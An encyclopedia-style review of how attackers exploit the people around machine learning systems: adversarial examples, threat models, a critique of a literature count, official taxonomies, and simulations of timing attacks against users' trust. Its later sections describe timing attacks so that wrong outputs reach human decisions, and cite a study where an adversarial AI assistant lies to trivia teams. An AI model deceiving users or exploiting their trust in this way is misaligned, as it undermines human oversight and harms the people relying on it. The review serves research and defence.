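# Human Factors as Attack Surfaces in Machine Learning Systems

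## What it means to attack the people around a machine learning model

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Many such programs are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A classifier might label a photograph as cat or dog, an email as spam or legitimate, or a medical scan as tumour or healthy tissue. Developers usually train a classifier on inputs that already carry the right label, then deploy it on unlabelled inputs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers make these systems fail and how defenders can stop them.

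Most of that research concerns the model itself. But people prepare the training data, monitor the model, read its outputs and decide what to do about them, and an attacker can work through those people instead. Engineers use the term "human factors" for the traits of people that affect how a system performs, such as what they notice, how fast they react and when they trust a machine. An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can act on a system. The glossary entry *attack surface*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), places those points on the system's boundary. A person who reads the model's outputs is therefore part of the attack surface if the system includes everything that produces the decision, but not if it includes only the model file and the server that runs it.

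### How an attacker fools a classifier

The best-known attack alters the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, calls an attack that modifies a deployed model's inputs "evasion" and the modified input an "adversarial example". The change, called the adversarial perturbation, is small and usually computed by an algorithm.

Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input value. A colour image stores three brightness values for each pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes this budget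 as common in tests on natural images such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, but uses 4/255 in its main experiments, which are on medical images. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values, and the attacker may change all of them by the full 8, which is about 3% of the brightness range. If the attack works, the classifier labels a picture of a frog as a truck, though a person still sees a frog.

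How the algorithm finds the right shifts depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*: the attacker works out which direction increases the model's error for each value, takes a small step that way, trims whatever exceeds ε, and repeats. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. This is harder, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model.

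Research on adversarial perturbations has involved people from the start, but mostly as an untested assumption. Researchers cap the perturbation at a budget, ε, so that a human observer will not notice it. However, ε is measured in brightness steps, and a test that uses it need not involve an observer. A change within the budget may be visible on a patch of clear sky, and one far outside it may raise no suspicion. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack of the second kind, in which black and white stickers made a classifier misread road signs.

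### From the model's output to a final decision

A wrong label does no harm by itself. Someone or something has to act on it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, set out the steps as a chain, which in words runs as follows:

input → model → output, with or without an explanation → person → final decision

In a clinic, for example, the input is a patient's record, the output is a suggested diagnosis, and the explanation is a paragraph of reasons written by a language model (a program that generates text). The doctor reads the diagnosis and the explanation, then decides. When no person checks the output, it becomes the decision.

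Several groups of people work along this chain or behind it. Data labellers come first, because people often label the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe "clean-label poisoning", in which the attacker plants altered examples in the training data but does not control their labels. Where people assign those labels, an altered example has to look ordinary enough that they don't notice the change.

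Operators act on the outputs of a running system. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. The detector passes the pages it is uncertain about to security analysts, who judge them by eye.

End users, such as patients, students, investors and drivers of partly automated cars, take a model's advice for their own purposes. Fan, Zhang and Yuan expect misleading explanations to mainly target users without expertise in the subject, because they have little else to judge the advice by.

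The engineers and administrators who build and run the system are also targets. Attackers reach them mostly through social engineering, which Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, define as a psychological attack that tries to persuade a victim to act as the attacker intends. They note that the most sophisticated intrusions into company networks often begin with social engineering. An attacker who takes over an engineer's account may be able to change the training data or the model directly, without needing a perturbation.

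A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and it can easily leave these people out. Eykholt and colleagues criticize an example from a 2023 security conference paper, in which a hospital employee opens a patient's record without good reason and makes other record requests as cover, so that the access-monitoring software will flag none of them for review. The threat model assumes the employee has white-box knowledge of the software. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get that knowledge, since the hospital's IT staff presumably run the monitoring. If a member of the IT staff helped, the two could bypass the software altogether. The result depends heavily on the employee's knowledge. With complete access records, the attack hid the improper request 77% of the time and the cover requests every time. With partial records, it hid the improper request 70% of the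 time and the cover requests 25% of the time.

More broadly, they object that researchers attack and defend models in isolation, even though a model is a small component of a larger system. For example, IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library, lists 31 defences against evasion, and by their account every one either filters the model's inputs or improves its performance on adversarial inputs.

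### The person as filter and the person as target

Once a person is in the chain, an attack can relate to that person in two quite different ways, and studies often blur them.

A model-targeted attack succeeds by making the model wrong, but the wrong output still has to get past a person. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) illustrates this with a car approaching a stop sign that an attacker has altered so that the car's software reads it as a speed limit sign. An attentive driver sees the stop sign and brakes. Even a driver who missed the sign may feel the car accelerate when it should slow down, and take over. If either driver intervenes, the car stops even though the attack on the model succeeded. The example is a thought experiment in a position paper, and how often real drivers catch such errors would have to be measured.

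A human-targeted attack exploits the perception, attention, timing or trust of a person who works with the model, and it need not change the model. *When AI Persuades* considers an attacker who cannot change the model, the input or the displayed answer, and who controls only how the accompanying explanation presents that answer. This attacker gains only when the model makes a mistake on its own and a polished explanation leads the user to accept it.

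A model that resists perturbations makes the first kind of attack harder, but it helps against a misleading explanation only if it also makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Giving the person an independent view of the input, and time to use it, could help against both.

Some attacks target both the model and its user. The 2025 paper also models an attacker who perturbs the input to mislead the model and chooses when to do so based on how much the user currently relies on the model. The analysis assumes that the perturbation never misleads the user's own judgement of the input, so a user answering without the model does no worse under attack. This is a reasonable simplification for a faint change to a photograph, but less so for a forged email.

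### Cognition, timing and trust

An attacker who works through a person can manipulate what the person perceives and infers, when things happen, or how much the person trusts the model.

The first of these is cognition. Montañez and colleagues divide it into perception, working memory (which includes attention), decision making and action, and argue that heavy workload, acute stress and declining vigilance weaken it. Under stress, attention can narrow to whatever caused the stress. For example, a reader frightened by an email about a blocked account focuses on the message and misses the sender's odd address.

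Timing covers exposure time (how long the person sees the input), reaction time (how long the person needs to notice and correct a fault), and the moment the attacker picks in a series of decisions. An attacker might wait until a car has steered itself without trouble for an hour before interfering with a road sign. Laboratory research on vigilance gives this some support. Montañez and colleagues trace that research to a 1948 experiment in which people watched a clock hand for occasional jumps, and many later studies have found that performance on many tasks declines substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. They caution that many of these laboratory tasks are dull and undemanding, and that it is an open question whether the decline carries over to a busy office.

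Trust is a person's belief that the model can be depended on. A client who accepts a poor investment tip because the assistant backed it with a journal citation has been misled through trust. The three overlap in practice. For instance, Fan and colleagues cite studies in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the machine's advice, so a deadline, which is a matter of timing, can have much the same effect as trust.

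That overlap is one reason to keep trust apart from reliance, which is how often a person's final decision follows the model. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by watching decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the research on reliance and explains why neither trust nor reliance can stand in for the other. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it, as a doctor on a crowded night shift might. A person may also trust a system a good deal and constantly agree with it, but only because they reach the same answers independently, so its advice doesn't change their decisions.

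Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and researchers call it automation bias when it comes from deferring to a machine. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that was correct. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Few studies so far measure this objectively. Raees and Papangelis kept 22 studies from 729 search results, and 20 of those used novices. The figures from this literature may therefore not generalize well to radiologists or security analysts.

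A measure of trust can still be useful to a security researcher. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked people to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and used the ratings to compute a trust miscalibration gap, which is mean trust in wrong answers with adversarial explanations minus mean trust in correct answers with ordinary ones. A positive gap means that people trust the wrong answers more. Even a gap of zero is a problem, because people then trust wrong answers as much as correct ones. But the gap does not measure the share of people who would have acted on the wrong answer.

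### Measuring success at the end of the chain

Most papers on evasion report the model success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output. What matters to the victim is the final success rate, the share of attempts in which the wrong output becomes the final decision or action, after any person has had the chance to stop it. In *Position*, Fan and colleagues argue that an attack which fools only the model is "only halfway successful". Written as probabilities, the argument becomes a product of two factors:

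final success rate = P(model wrong) × P(person accepts the output, given that it is wrong)

In a hypothetical example, an attack makes the model wrong in 90 of 100 attempts, and the person who checks the outputs accepts 30% of the wrong ones. The attacker then gets the intended result in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of attempts. A paper that reported only the 90% would overstate the danger more than threefold.

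The size of the overstatement depends on the setting. In a fully automated system the second factor is 1, so there is no overstatement. Where a person does check, Fan and colleagues expect closer scrutiny when mistakes are serious and there is time to think, and less when the stakes are low or the decision is urgent. Few papers on adversarial attacks study people, so the second factor is mostly missing from the literature.

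The rate at which an attack fools a model in one paper can be multiplied by the rate at which people accept wrong outputs in another only if the wrong outputs are alike in both. Acceptance depends on the particular errors the attack produces, and errors that are easy to produce may also be easy to spot. A larger perturbation, for example, may fool the model more often but also be noticed more often by the person. Users who have seen a few glaring errors also tend to stop following the model, so further attacks on it achieve little.

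When an attacker targets people and leaves the model alone, the first factor is the model's ordinary error rate, and the attacker tries to raise the second. An accurate model therefore limits what the attacker can gain, however persuasive the explanations are. The formula does not cover attacks that work without a wrong output. Someone who talks a guard into ignoring a correct alarm exploits under-reliance, and someone who steals an engineer's password may not need any output from the model.

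## Counting the research that studies people

Few papers on adversarial attacks involve the people who use the attacked model. In a 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues judged that nine of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks and defences from 2021 to 2025 engage meaningfully with human-related topics. That is 0.097%, though they print 0.09%. The figure's reliability depends on which papers they started from and how they sorted them.

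### From 9,275 papers to nine

Fan and colleagues started from security researcher Nicholas Carlini's list of adversarial machine learning papers on arXiv, a public server where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They took the entries for 2021 to 2025 and narrowed them down in three steps.

The first step was a keyword filter, which kept any paper whose title or abstract contained at least one of a set of terms such as "human", "trust", "perception", "decision-making" and "confidence". (Fan and colleagues give the number of terms as 15 but list 14.) This left 5,719 papers, or 62%.

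Next, they compared the abstracts by meaning with short descriptions of six human-related categories. They used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two such lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, which usually means the texts have little in common. Fan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 as a compromise between catching relevant papers and excluding irrelevant ones.

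Finally, they checked the results by hand, and nine papers remained:

| Year | Papers on the list | Human perception | Trust in AI | Impact on decision-making | Usability and user experience | Human-in-the-loop | Ethical and social implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,713 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,978 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,221 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
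| 2024 | 2,717 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 (part) | 646 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9,275 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three categories contain no papers, including the two most relevant to whether an attack changes what a person does: decision-making and human-in-the-loop. Three of the nine papers concern ethical and social implications, and a paper can address these without examining an attack that works through a person.

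The empty columns may exaggerate the gap, however. The entries add up to nine, so each paper appears in only one category. A study that measured both trust and decisions could be listed under trust and leave the decision-making column at zero.

The rows don't show a trend either. From 2022 to 2024, the rate was nine in 6,916 papers, or about 1.3 per thousand. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one among the 646 papers from 2025, so finding none is little evidence of a change.

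### What the sorting could miss

The keyword filter let through most of the list because its terms have other meanings in this field. "Confidence" is usually a score the model assigns to its output, and "behavior" often refers to what the model does. Nearly every paper on image perturbations has a reason to mention humans, because they are not supposed to notice the perturbation. If the filter matched parts of words, "mental" would also have matched every abstract containing "experimental".

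Newer papers show the same problem. A continuation of Carlini's list, hosted by Waseda University, includes August 2026 titles about "high confidence" in face recognition and "human-like evasion" of content moderation, but neither phrase suggests a study of people.

These false matches do little harm, since the later steps can remove them. Papers that the filter wrongly drops are a bigger problem. The first step drops a paper whose abstract mentions radiologists, drivers or study participants but uses none of the chosen terms.

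The similarity threshold probably loses more papers, because an embedding represents the abstract as a whole. Suppose an abstract mostly describes the algorithm behind a new attack on a spam filter and mentions only in its last sentence that the researchers tested the emails on 50 readers. That abstract will resemble other abstracts about algorithms more than a description of trust or decision-making, so it may fall below 0.4 even though the paper contains the kind of evidence the count is meant to include.

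The last step is hard to check because Fan and colleagues don't report how many papers passed the threshold, define meaningful engagement, or name the nine papers. Another reader with the same list could reasonably select five papers or fifteen.

### What the list could miss

The list covers only arXiv, and researchers who study people often publish elsewhere. The clearest example is *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which is about how the timing of attacks on a model affects its users' trust and reliance. It appeared in the proceedings of IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, and seems to have no arXiv version. If so, the count could not have included it, although it fits the topic very closely.

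Li and Yin's *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) examines how altered explanations can steer people's decisions. It was on arXiv in time, but the decision-making column for 2024 is empty. The list may lack the paper because it is about manipulating explanations and not the model's inputs, or the sorting may have dropped it. It could also be the single 2024 entry under trust, or the one under ethical and social implications, because one of its results concerns fairness between groups.

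Fan and colleagues' table also seems to miss studies that they cite. They cite a 2021 article in *Nature Communications* by Zhou and colleagues, whose title describes it as a "machine and human reader study" of adversarial images in medical diagnosis, but the table has no entries for 2021. They also cite a 2023 article in the same journal by Veerabadran and colleagues, on subtle image manipulations that influence both human and machine perception, but the perception column for 2023 is zero. The list may omit both articles or file them under the year of an earlier preprint. Either way, the yearly counts are likely to miss other works too.

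The list is also missing recent papers. The count seems to stop around the spring of 2025, since 646 papers are just under three months' worth at the 2024 rate of about 226 a month. Carlini's list stopped updating in September 2025 with 13,697 entries, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The continuation has since added 2,806 papers, up to 1 September 2026. The count also misses a study with more than 200 users that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026.

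Repeating the count on the continuation would not settle the matter, because a program selects its entries and the Waseda group trained that program on the original list. The program therefore favours papers that resemble the old entries, and a study of users written in the vocabulary of psychology may score too low to be included.

### How much the errors matter

Even a large undercount would leave the share small. If the procedure missed nine relevant papers for every one it found, the true number would be 90, which is just under 1% of the list. The share would reach 5% only if there were about 464 relevant papers and the procedure had missed 98% of them, which is hard to believe even with the weaknesses above.

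The denominator is a separate problem, because many papers on such a list have no reason to involve people. The August 2026 entries, for example, include a theoretical paper on how many training examples a certain learning method needs to be robust. A more informative measure would be the share of papers that tested a human checker, among those that claim an attack would do harm where a person checks the output. Fan and colleagues did not measure this share, which could be well above 0.1% and still be low.

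Nine in 9,275 is therefore best read as an estimate, probably a low one, for arXiv papers about adversarial machine learning up to about early 2025. It is good evidence that this literature rarely studies people, but poor evidence of how much is known about attacks on them.

In an earlier survey with a different scope, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed all the adversarial machine learning papers that had recently appeared at top security conferences. They looked for blind spots that separate research from security practice, a broader question than whether a study included people. Covering only these conferences excluded unreviewed preprints, but it also excluded artificial intelligence conferences such as IJCAI and conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers study how people use computers.

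### Who first treated trust as an attack surface

The narrow search also bears on a claim to be first. In the same position paper, Fan and colleagues simulate an attacker who times attacks according to how much the user currently relies on the model. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to "explicitly leverage dynamic human trust as an attack surface" in a series of decisions that a person makes with a model's help.

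Lu and colleagues had done something very similar two years earlier. Their attacker cannot see the user's trust, so a statistical model infers it from the user's behaviour. Before each task, the algorithm decides whether to attack by weighing the expected gain against drawbacks such as the risk of exposure. Fan and colleagues cite this paper several times, but for what it implies about users: that they hesitate to rely on a model after a few conspicuous errors, that self-confident people defer to it less, and that past experience with it shapes later decisions.

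The two attackers do have opposite goals. The attacker in the 2023 paper tries to destroy trust so that people stop using a good model, while the one in the 2025 paper needs trust to stay high so that wrong outputs reach the final decision. This difference could justify the claim if not for a third paper.

*Learning to Lie*, on the programme of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, places an adversarial assistant in a team with three people who answer trivia questions. The assistant learns a model of how their trust in it changes and uses that model to push the group towards worse decisions. A later version of the paper reports that the assistant could harm the team using either of two models of trust.

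Fan and colleagues' attack is less new than the claim suggests, because the general idea of modelling a user's changing trust in order to exploit it had already been published. Their attack is new in that an outsider perturbs the inputs of an honest model to exploit trust that stays high. The outsider in the 2023 paper also perturbs an honest model's inputs, but tries to destroy trust. The trivia assistant exploits trust, but is itself the attacker.

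### The same questions under other names

Much of the relevant knowledge comes from fields that rarely use the word "adversarial". Fan and colleagues group earlier studies under six factors that help explain when people rely on a model: the model's accuracy, the user's self-confidence, the risk, complexity and urgency of the task, and the user's past experience with the system. Their table cites 26 works. Judging by the titles, only two involve adversarial attacks, and the other 24 are about ordinary collaboration between people and machines.

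Researchers in human-computer interaction call these topics trust calibration, appropriate reliance or algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance kept only 22 studies, but that is more than twice as many as Fan and colleagues found in all of Carlini's list. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the review didn't require studies to involve an attacker.

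A finding from this research can become part of an attack with little change. A 2021 study by Lu and Yin found that people judge a model largely by whether it agrees with them on tasks where they feel sure of the answer. The finding did not concern security, but Lu and colleagues turned it into a rule that an attack should target easy tasks, because users will notice when the model fails on them.

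Other findings transfer less well because the evidence conflicts, so they don't give attackers or defenders a reliable rule. On task complexity, Fan and colleagues cite some studies that found more trust on simple tasks, others that found more on complex ones, and several in which trust was lowest at medium complexity. On risk, they cite some work suggesting that people are more willing to use a model when errors have serious consequences, and other work suggesting that people become more cautious.

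The fields also differ in how they test people. Fan and colleagues point out that most adversarial studies with human participants treat the person and the model as independent. Researchers show both the same altered input and check whether each gets it wrong. In a typical reliance study, the participant sees the model's answer before making a final decision. Only this second design measures how often people accept a wrong output, a rate that most estimates of final success omit.

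Research on social engineering is a third source. The 2020 review by Montañez and colleagues covers workload, stress and declining vigilance, which affect a clerk reading a forged email in much the same way as an analyst reading a model's alerts. A study of human-targeted attacks on machine learning needs an attacker, a model and a user. Social engineering research usually lacks the model and reliance studies usually lack the attacker, so both fields can supply hypotheses about such attacks but seldom test them directly.

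### People in the official taxonomies

Security teams use published catalogues of attacks as checklists, so it matters whether those catalogues include people. The 2025 NIST taxonomy mostly doesn't treat people as targets. For models that classify or predict, its main classes are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For models that generate text or images, they include supply-chain attacks and prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Each class describes something the attacker does to the model, its data or its inputs. Data labellers and analysts appear in the examples, but deceiving them is not a separate class.

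MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Alongside "Evade AI Model", it lists "Phishing" and "User Execution", in which a victim runs something harmful, such as a malicious model file. Both use the person mainly as a way into the system. ATLAS also has an entry for manipulating the parts of a language model's answer that make it look trustworthy, such as citations. This attack is human-targeted in the full sense, since it succeeds only if the reader believes the answer.

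OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included a separate entry called "Overreliance" in its first list for applications built on language models, from 2023. The 2025 edition dropped that entry and discusses over-reliance under "Misinformation", as something that makes false output more harmful. OWASP's separate list for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". That entry covers attackers who exploit a person's trust, whereas over-reliance can occur without an attacker.

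The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight and attacks on AI systems in neighbouring articles. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Among other things, overseers must be able to stay aware of "automation bias", understand the system's limits, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, including data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

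Article 14 treats over-reliance as a human tendency and does not mention that someone might provoke it on purpose. The attacks that Article 15 lists by name all act on the model or its data. An attack that leaves the model alone but rewrites its explanations so that users accept its mistakes does not fit neatly under either article. Article 15 may still apply, because it also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's "use" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Whether a user's misplaced trust counts as such a vulnerability depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which the article does not settle.

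## Simulations of when to attack a person who relies on a model

Adversarial machine learning researchers rarely study people, so they have little direct evidence on when to attack someone who relies on a model. In their 2025 position paper, Fan and colleagues study this question by simulating a person who works through ten tasks with a model's help and an attacker who chooses which tasks to attack. The attacker has white-box knowledge of the whole system, including the rule the person uses to decide whether to rely on the model. The attacker can change the model's output on the chosen tasks but cannot mislead the person's own judgement.

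### How the simulated person decides

The person carries a reliance score, written r\*, from one task to the next. After each task, the person rates the experience with a new score, r, and the two combine:

r\*(next) = α · r\* + (1 − α) · r

The weight α (alpha) sets how much the past counts. With α at 0.8, the old score makes up 80% of the new one, so a single bad experience moves it only a little. The person follows the model if r\* is at or above a threshold and answers alone otherwise.

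The new score r is a weighted mix of how well the model seemed to perform and a sum of four other factors. Self-confidence lowers reliance linearly, and time pressure raises it linearly. Risk lowers it along an exponential curve, although the studies on risk conflict. Complexity enters as a squared term with a positive weight, so its contribution can only rise, even though Fan and colleagues describe reliance as growing with complexity and then possibly declining.

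None of these choices affects the results. Fan and colleagues set the four factors to zero in their mathematical derivation and give no values for them in the simulation. The model therefore describes a person who reacts only to past performance.

The framework includes a second check, in which the person judges whether the model's output looks acceptable. A person who relies on the model but finds its output unacceptable switches to a fallback, such as a safe default. Fan and colleagues leave this check out of the derivation and assume that a person who relies on the model takes its answer, right or wrong, and a person who doesn't gives their own.

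### What the simulation found

In the main setting, the model is right 80% of the time and the person 90%, and their errors are independent. The weight α is 0.8, the threshold is 0.7 and reliance starts at 0.8, so the person always follows the model on the first task. Fan and colleagues tried every number of attacks from zero to ten. They measured damage with an attack score, the average error of the final decisions over the ten tasks.

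In the simulations, two attacks worked best. With more than two, the highest and median scores levelled off or fell. Fan and colleagues attribute this to lost trust, because later attacks can't mislead a person who has stopped following the model. When there were two attacks, placing one at the start and one at the end worked better than two in a row. They argue that the correct answers in between rebuild the person's reliance on the model before the second attack.

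In the simulations, damage rose as the person's accuracy fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and it was worst when the person and the model were both weak. Damage also rose as the threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.1, meaning that the person trusted more easily. These results are plausible, but the set-up makes them almost inevitable. For instance, if an attack can never push reliance below the threshold, the person follows every attacked output.

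### Two attacks worked by hand

Fan and colleagues analysed pairs of attacks with fixed ratings of 0.3 after an attacked task and 0.7 after any other. The calculation below uses those ratings but is not in their paper. It assumes that an attack always makes the model wrong, and that the expected error is 1 when the person follows an attacked output, 0.2 when the person follows an ordinary output, and 0.1 when the person answers alone.

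Suppose the attacker attacks the first and last tasks. Reliance starts at 0.8, so the person follows the model and the first attack succeeds. The new reliance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, which is exactly the threshold, so the person keeps following the model. Each of the next eight tasks has a rating of 0.7, which leaves reliance at 0.70, and the attack on the last task succeeds too. The total error is 1 + 8 × 0.2 + 1 = 3.6, and the attack score is 0.36.

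If the attacker targets the first two tasks, both attacks succeed, but reliance then falls to 0.62. Later ratings of 0.7 raise it towards 0.7 but never all the way, so the person answers the other eight tasks alone, and the score is 0.28. If the attacker targets the last two tasks, the first attack succeeds and reliance drops to about 0.63, so the person answers the tenth task alone, and the score is 0.27.

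Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.71 changes the ranking:

| Tasks attacked | Attack score, threshold 0.70 | Attack score, threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First only | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last only | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| First and last | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| First two | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Last two | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At a threshold of 0.71, the first attack ends the person's reliance for good, so spacing the attacks gains nothing. The best plan is a single attack on the last task, so the finding that two attacks are best no longer holds either. At 0.70, the hand calculation reproduces that finding, since three attacks reach at most 0.35 and four at most 0.34. But this happens because reliance exactly equals the threshold after the first attack, and a rounding error in a computer program could put it on either side.

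The calculation also casts doubt on the explanation. With these ratings, reliance never recovers once it drops below 0.70, because ratings of 0.7 can't raise a lower average to 0.7. The first-and-last attack succeeds because the person never stops relying on the model. For reliance to recover, the person would have to give ratings above the threshold after ordinary tasks.

A related problem is that Fan and colleagues assume a low α in the derivation but use 0.8 in the simulation. They say that a low α, which makes one bad experience end reliance at once, better reflects most real-world behaviour. With α at 0.2 and the threshold at 0.70, reliance falls to 0.40 after a first attack and never returns to the threshold. The pairs then score 0.19, 0.19 and 0.27, as they do with the higher threshold.

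The main runs used random ratings, and the paper's description of them is hard to reconcile with the results. It says ratings fall between 0.7 and 1 when the person relies on the model, and between 0 and 0.3 when the person overrides it. If a person's trust starts at 0.8 and every rating is at least 0.7, trust can never drop below 0.7. Attacks would then not reduce trust, and ten attacks would do more damage than two. The program presumably treated some attacked tasks as overrides, but the paper does not say so.

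### Ordinary errors in the score

The attack score has another weakness: it counts every wrong final decision, including those the attacker did not cause. A person who always follows the unattacked model already produces a score of 0.20. In the derivation, a single attack on the first task ends the person's reliance, so the score is

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

By this measure, the attacked person does slightly better than someone who was not attacked. The attack causes one error, but it drives the person away from a model that is less accurate than they are, which prevents 0.9 errors over the remaining nine tasks.

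Subtracting the unattacked score would give a fairer measure. At the 0.70 threshold, the first-and-last attack adds 0.16 to the unattacked score, the first-two attack adds 0.08 and the last-two attack adds 0.07. The correction matters most in the sensitivity tests. When the model's accuracy is 0.2, a person who follows it is wrong 80% of the time before any attack, so a high score is weak evidence that the attack worked.

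The best timing for a single attack depends on whether the person or the model is more accurate. Fan and colleagues conclude that the attacker should wait until the last task if the person is more accurate. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the model is right 90% of the time and the person 80%, the same formulas give an expected error rate of 0.28 for an early attack, 0.19 for a late one and 0.10 for no attack. The attacker should then attack early, because the person stops relying on the more accurate model, which adds 0.9 expected errors over the other nine tasks. Fan and colleagues assume a more accurate person as the cautious choice and say that this assumption does not always hold. Organisations often adopt a model because it is more accurate than the staff who use it.

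### Trust models fitted to people

Other researchers have used people's recorded decisions to estimate how reliance changes. For *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) collected decisions from 245 people recruited online. Each participant saw 20 short profiles, with details such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. A model gave advice that was right on 15 of the 20, and participants learned the correct answer after each decision. They gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 or 20 points for a wrong one, depending on their group.

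They described this behaviour with a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves with certain probabilities between a few states that nobody can observe directly. Here the states are levels of trust, and the data favoured three: low, medium and high. One part of the model estimates the starting level from the person's background and the first task. Another estimates the chance of moving between levels, given the current task and whether the last decision to accept or reject the advice was right. A third estimates the chance of accepting the advice at each level. Fan and colleagues assumed that a person always follows the advice above a threshold, whereas here a person may reject it even at high trust.

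Li and colleagues compared the hidden Markov model with several alternatives, including an explicit trust formula that uses a weighted average of past trust. This formula is closest to Fan and colleagues' rule, though its weights came from data. It sometimes predicted the whole group's behaviour as well as the hidden Markov model did, but it was significantly worse at predicting individuals, which an attacker needs to do to time attacks against one person.

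The fitted model also gives limited support to the idea that correct answers rebuild trust. Trust was less likely to fall after correct advice than after wrong advice. But correct advice raised the chance of moving to a higher level of trust only when the person had rejected it, and then only slightly. Trust was also more stable when mistakes had worse consequences, so reliance should probably change more slowly in a simulation of high-stakes work than in one of casual use.

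The data are also limited because the wrong advice came from ordinary errors, the participants were not experts, and they saw the right answer every time. Li and colleagues caution that the model may not carry over to settings without immediate feedback, which include much of medicine and security work.

Lu and colleagues simulate an attacker who wants people to abandon a good model and who uses a model of this kind to infer their trust. The trust model takes into account whether the person feels confident about a task and whether the attacker has altered the task's input. The attacker looks up to two tasks ahead when weighing the gain from an attack against its downsides.

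They tested this attacker on simulated people, some of whom behaved according to a model fitted to data from their earlier experiment with 225 participants. The attacker gained 0.5 each time a person rejected the machine learning model's advice and lost between 0 and 0.3 for each attack. The algorithm did about as well as attacking every task when the penalty for attacking was low, and about as well as never attacking when it was high. At penalties in between, it did clearly better than both.

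A second test used two invented types of people, sceptics and people who generally accept the model's advice unless it is obviously wrong. For the second type, an attack on a task they feel sure about cuts acceptance from 90% to 20%, which is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the attacker. An attack on a task they feel unsure about is worth 0.10, and an attack on a sceptic is worth 0.05. The test subtracts 0.2 for each attack, so only the first kind leaves the attacker with a net gain. The algorithm's advantage in this test depends on acceptance rates that Lu and colleagues chose.

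In the trivia study, *Learning to Lie*, people divide influence points among themselves and the assistant in each round. The paper compares how well a formula from psychology and a neural network fitted to data predict this division. The formula bases trust on how many right and wrong answers a team member has given, regardless of their order. The network uses performance over the last five rounds, so recent errors count more. On teams it had not seen, the network predicted the division better than the formula, which did worse than assuming that everyone always gets equal points.

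The attacker then used each model to plan when to lie to real teams. Planning with the network significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams (p < 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the attack had no effect). Planning with the formula lowered the scores of 12 teams, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The abstract of a later version describes the formula as not far behind in prediction. Either way, a rule that sounds psychologically reasonable can still predict people badly, and Fan and colleagues did not check theirs against any behaviour.

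### Attackers and users as players in a game

In all of these simulations, the person never considers that somebody might be timing the errors. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can model a person who does. Economists have long studied a similar problem. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) considers a consultant who, with some probability, always works hard, and who otherwise may act strategically. One of its central questions is whether the strategic consultant builds a good reputation through hard work and then "milks" it by slacking off. The first-and-last attack follows the same logic, but the consultant's client knows that good work may be a way to win trust.

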